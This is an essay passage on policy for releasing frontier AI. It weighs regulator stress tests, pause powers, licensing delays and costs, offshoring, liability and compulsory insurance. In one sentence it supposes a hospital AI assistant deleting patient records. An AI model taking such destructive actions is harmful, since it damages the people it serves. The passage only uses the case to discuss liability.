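Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview voluntarily. "No regulator had the authority to demand it," Just Security observes, and no government could have stopped a company that chose to release such a model. The next developer might be less scrupulous, or might publish its model's weights. Even Anthropic's restriction was imperfect, since reports emerged within weeks that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos.

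The Just Security article proposes that regulators test a model before its wide release and pause the release if the model crosses a preset threshold of harm, such as California's 50 deaths or billion dollars in damage. It compares this to a stress test for banks. Developers could train and refine a model without interference until they wanted to release it to the public. The Federal Trade Commission or a new agency would enforce the threshold. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by requiring safety evaluations and a way to shut a model down. Critics of that bill said that training computation was a poor measure of danger and that the shutdown rule would discourage open development. The article argues that a pause before release avoids discouraging open development because nobody has to recall a released model.

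That answer is partly too optimistic. A developer that wants to publish weights would still face the pause, and it might never pass the regulator's review if the regulator assumed, as it should, that users will remove the safeguards. The proposal also would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during testing. California's threshold would have to be rewritten to include attacks that people direct.

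### The case against a licence

If a developer needs a licence to release a model, a slow regulator keeps even safe models off the market, and the defenders who want them have to wait too. If the regulator only has a power to pause a release, the developer can go ahead unless the regulator acts in time, so delay can let a dangerous model out.

Delays are likely because few people can test these models well. Suppose developers submit 20 models a year and each takes one team 60 working days to examine. A team that works 220 days a year could examine between three and four models, so the regulator would need at least six teams to keep up. With three teams, it would finish 11 models a year and the queue would grow by nine. If AISI's trend from before February 2026 continued, the length of cyber task that models can complete would grow by about 56% during a 90-day wait, so the test might no longer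 reflect what rivals were selling.

Licensing could also delay safety improvements. If every substantial change needed approval, a developer with a better filter would have to keep using the old one while it waited. Lawmakers could exempt safety improvements, but they would have to word the exemption so that a company couldn't pass off a more capable model as a safety update.

Large companies can absorb the cost of a licence more easily than smaller ones. If an application cost $20 million, a company with revenue of $20 billion would pay 0.1% of its revenue, and one with revenue of $100 million would pay 20%. The state laws reduce this problem by placing the fullest duties on developers that earn more than $500 million a year. But a developer's revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. A small company that trained a model capable of attacking a power grid would have to publish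 basic facts about it, such as its release date and intended uses, but not a risk assessment. California's legislature acknowledged that smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in future, and state officials must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions.

The third objection is that work will move abroad. Companies can't escape these laws just by moving their headquarters, since the EU regulates models sold there and New York covers models that operate in the state. But an attacker can still download open weights from another country, such as those of GLM-5.3. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that the United States tried to restrict exports of strong encryption in the 1990s and largely gave up by 2000, because people could copy the software at almost no cost. They also point to satellite navigation. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions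 of dollars on their own systems partly because Washington could deny them GPS, and a country that fears losing access to American models has a similar reason to build its own.

This objection limits what a national licence can achieve, but a licence would still cover the most capable models, which for now are mostly American and closed, and could preserve the months before others catch up. It would be most useful for open-weight models, while a pause power seems better suited to models the developer can still switch off if the regulator acts late.

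### Paying for the damage afterwards

Courts could help reduce these risks without approving releases in advance. A developer that expects to pay for the harm its model causes has a reason to test thoroughly and to delay release when that is worthwhile, and it knows its own model better than a regulator does. The New York and Illinois laws don't let victims sue for violations of the new duties, but they preserve people's existing rights under other law, so a utility could still try to show that a developer had been negligent. Evidence that the developer ignored a published framework might help the utility's case.

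Liability works best when the loss is moderate and the cause is clear. If a hospital's AI assistant, acting within its permissions, deleted patient records, logs could show what happened and a large developer could afford to pay for the loss. The harm might be far below a billion dollars, so state safety laws would not cover it, but the hospital could still claim damages.

Responsibility is harder to establish for attacks. A developer can argue that the harm was caused by the criminal, or by the utility that left a default password in place, and New York's law expressly preserves the developer's right to make that argument. It may also be unclear which developer to hold responsible, as in Monterrey, where the intruder used two companies' models.

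A very large loss causes a further problem, because a company can't pay more than it has. In the earlier example, a $300 million delay was worthwhile for society because it lowered the chance of a $50 billion outage from 2% to 1%. But suppose the developer could pay at most $10 billion before going bankrupt:

| What the developer could pay | Expected payment that the delay avoids | Does waiting pay for the developer? |
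|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1% of 10 billion = $100 million | No |
| $30 billion | 1% of 30 billion = $300 million | It breaks even |
| $50 billion | 1% of 50 billion = $500 million | Yes |

If victims could prove their case only half the time, even a developer able to pay the full $50 billion would expect to save just $250 million by waiting, and would release the model. Higher damages can't change that decision for a company already risking everything it owns.

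Compulsory insurance would help with the first of these problems. If the law required $30 billion of cover, an insurer would want to examine the model before agreeing to share the risk, and could stop the release by refusing, just as a regulator could. But insurers set prices from past claims, and there have been almost none of this kind. They might charge far too little, or decline to cover any capable model. For harms that no company or insurer can pay for, somebody has to judge the model before it is released.
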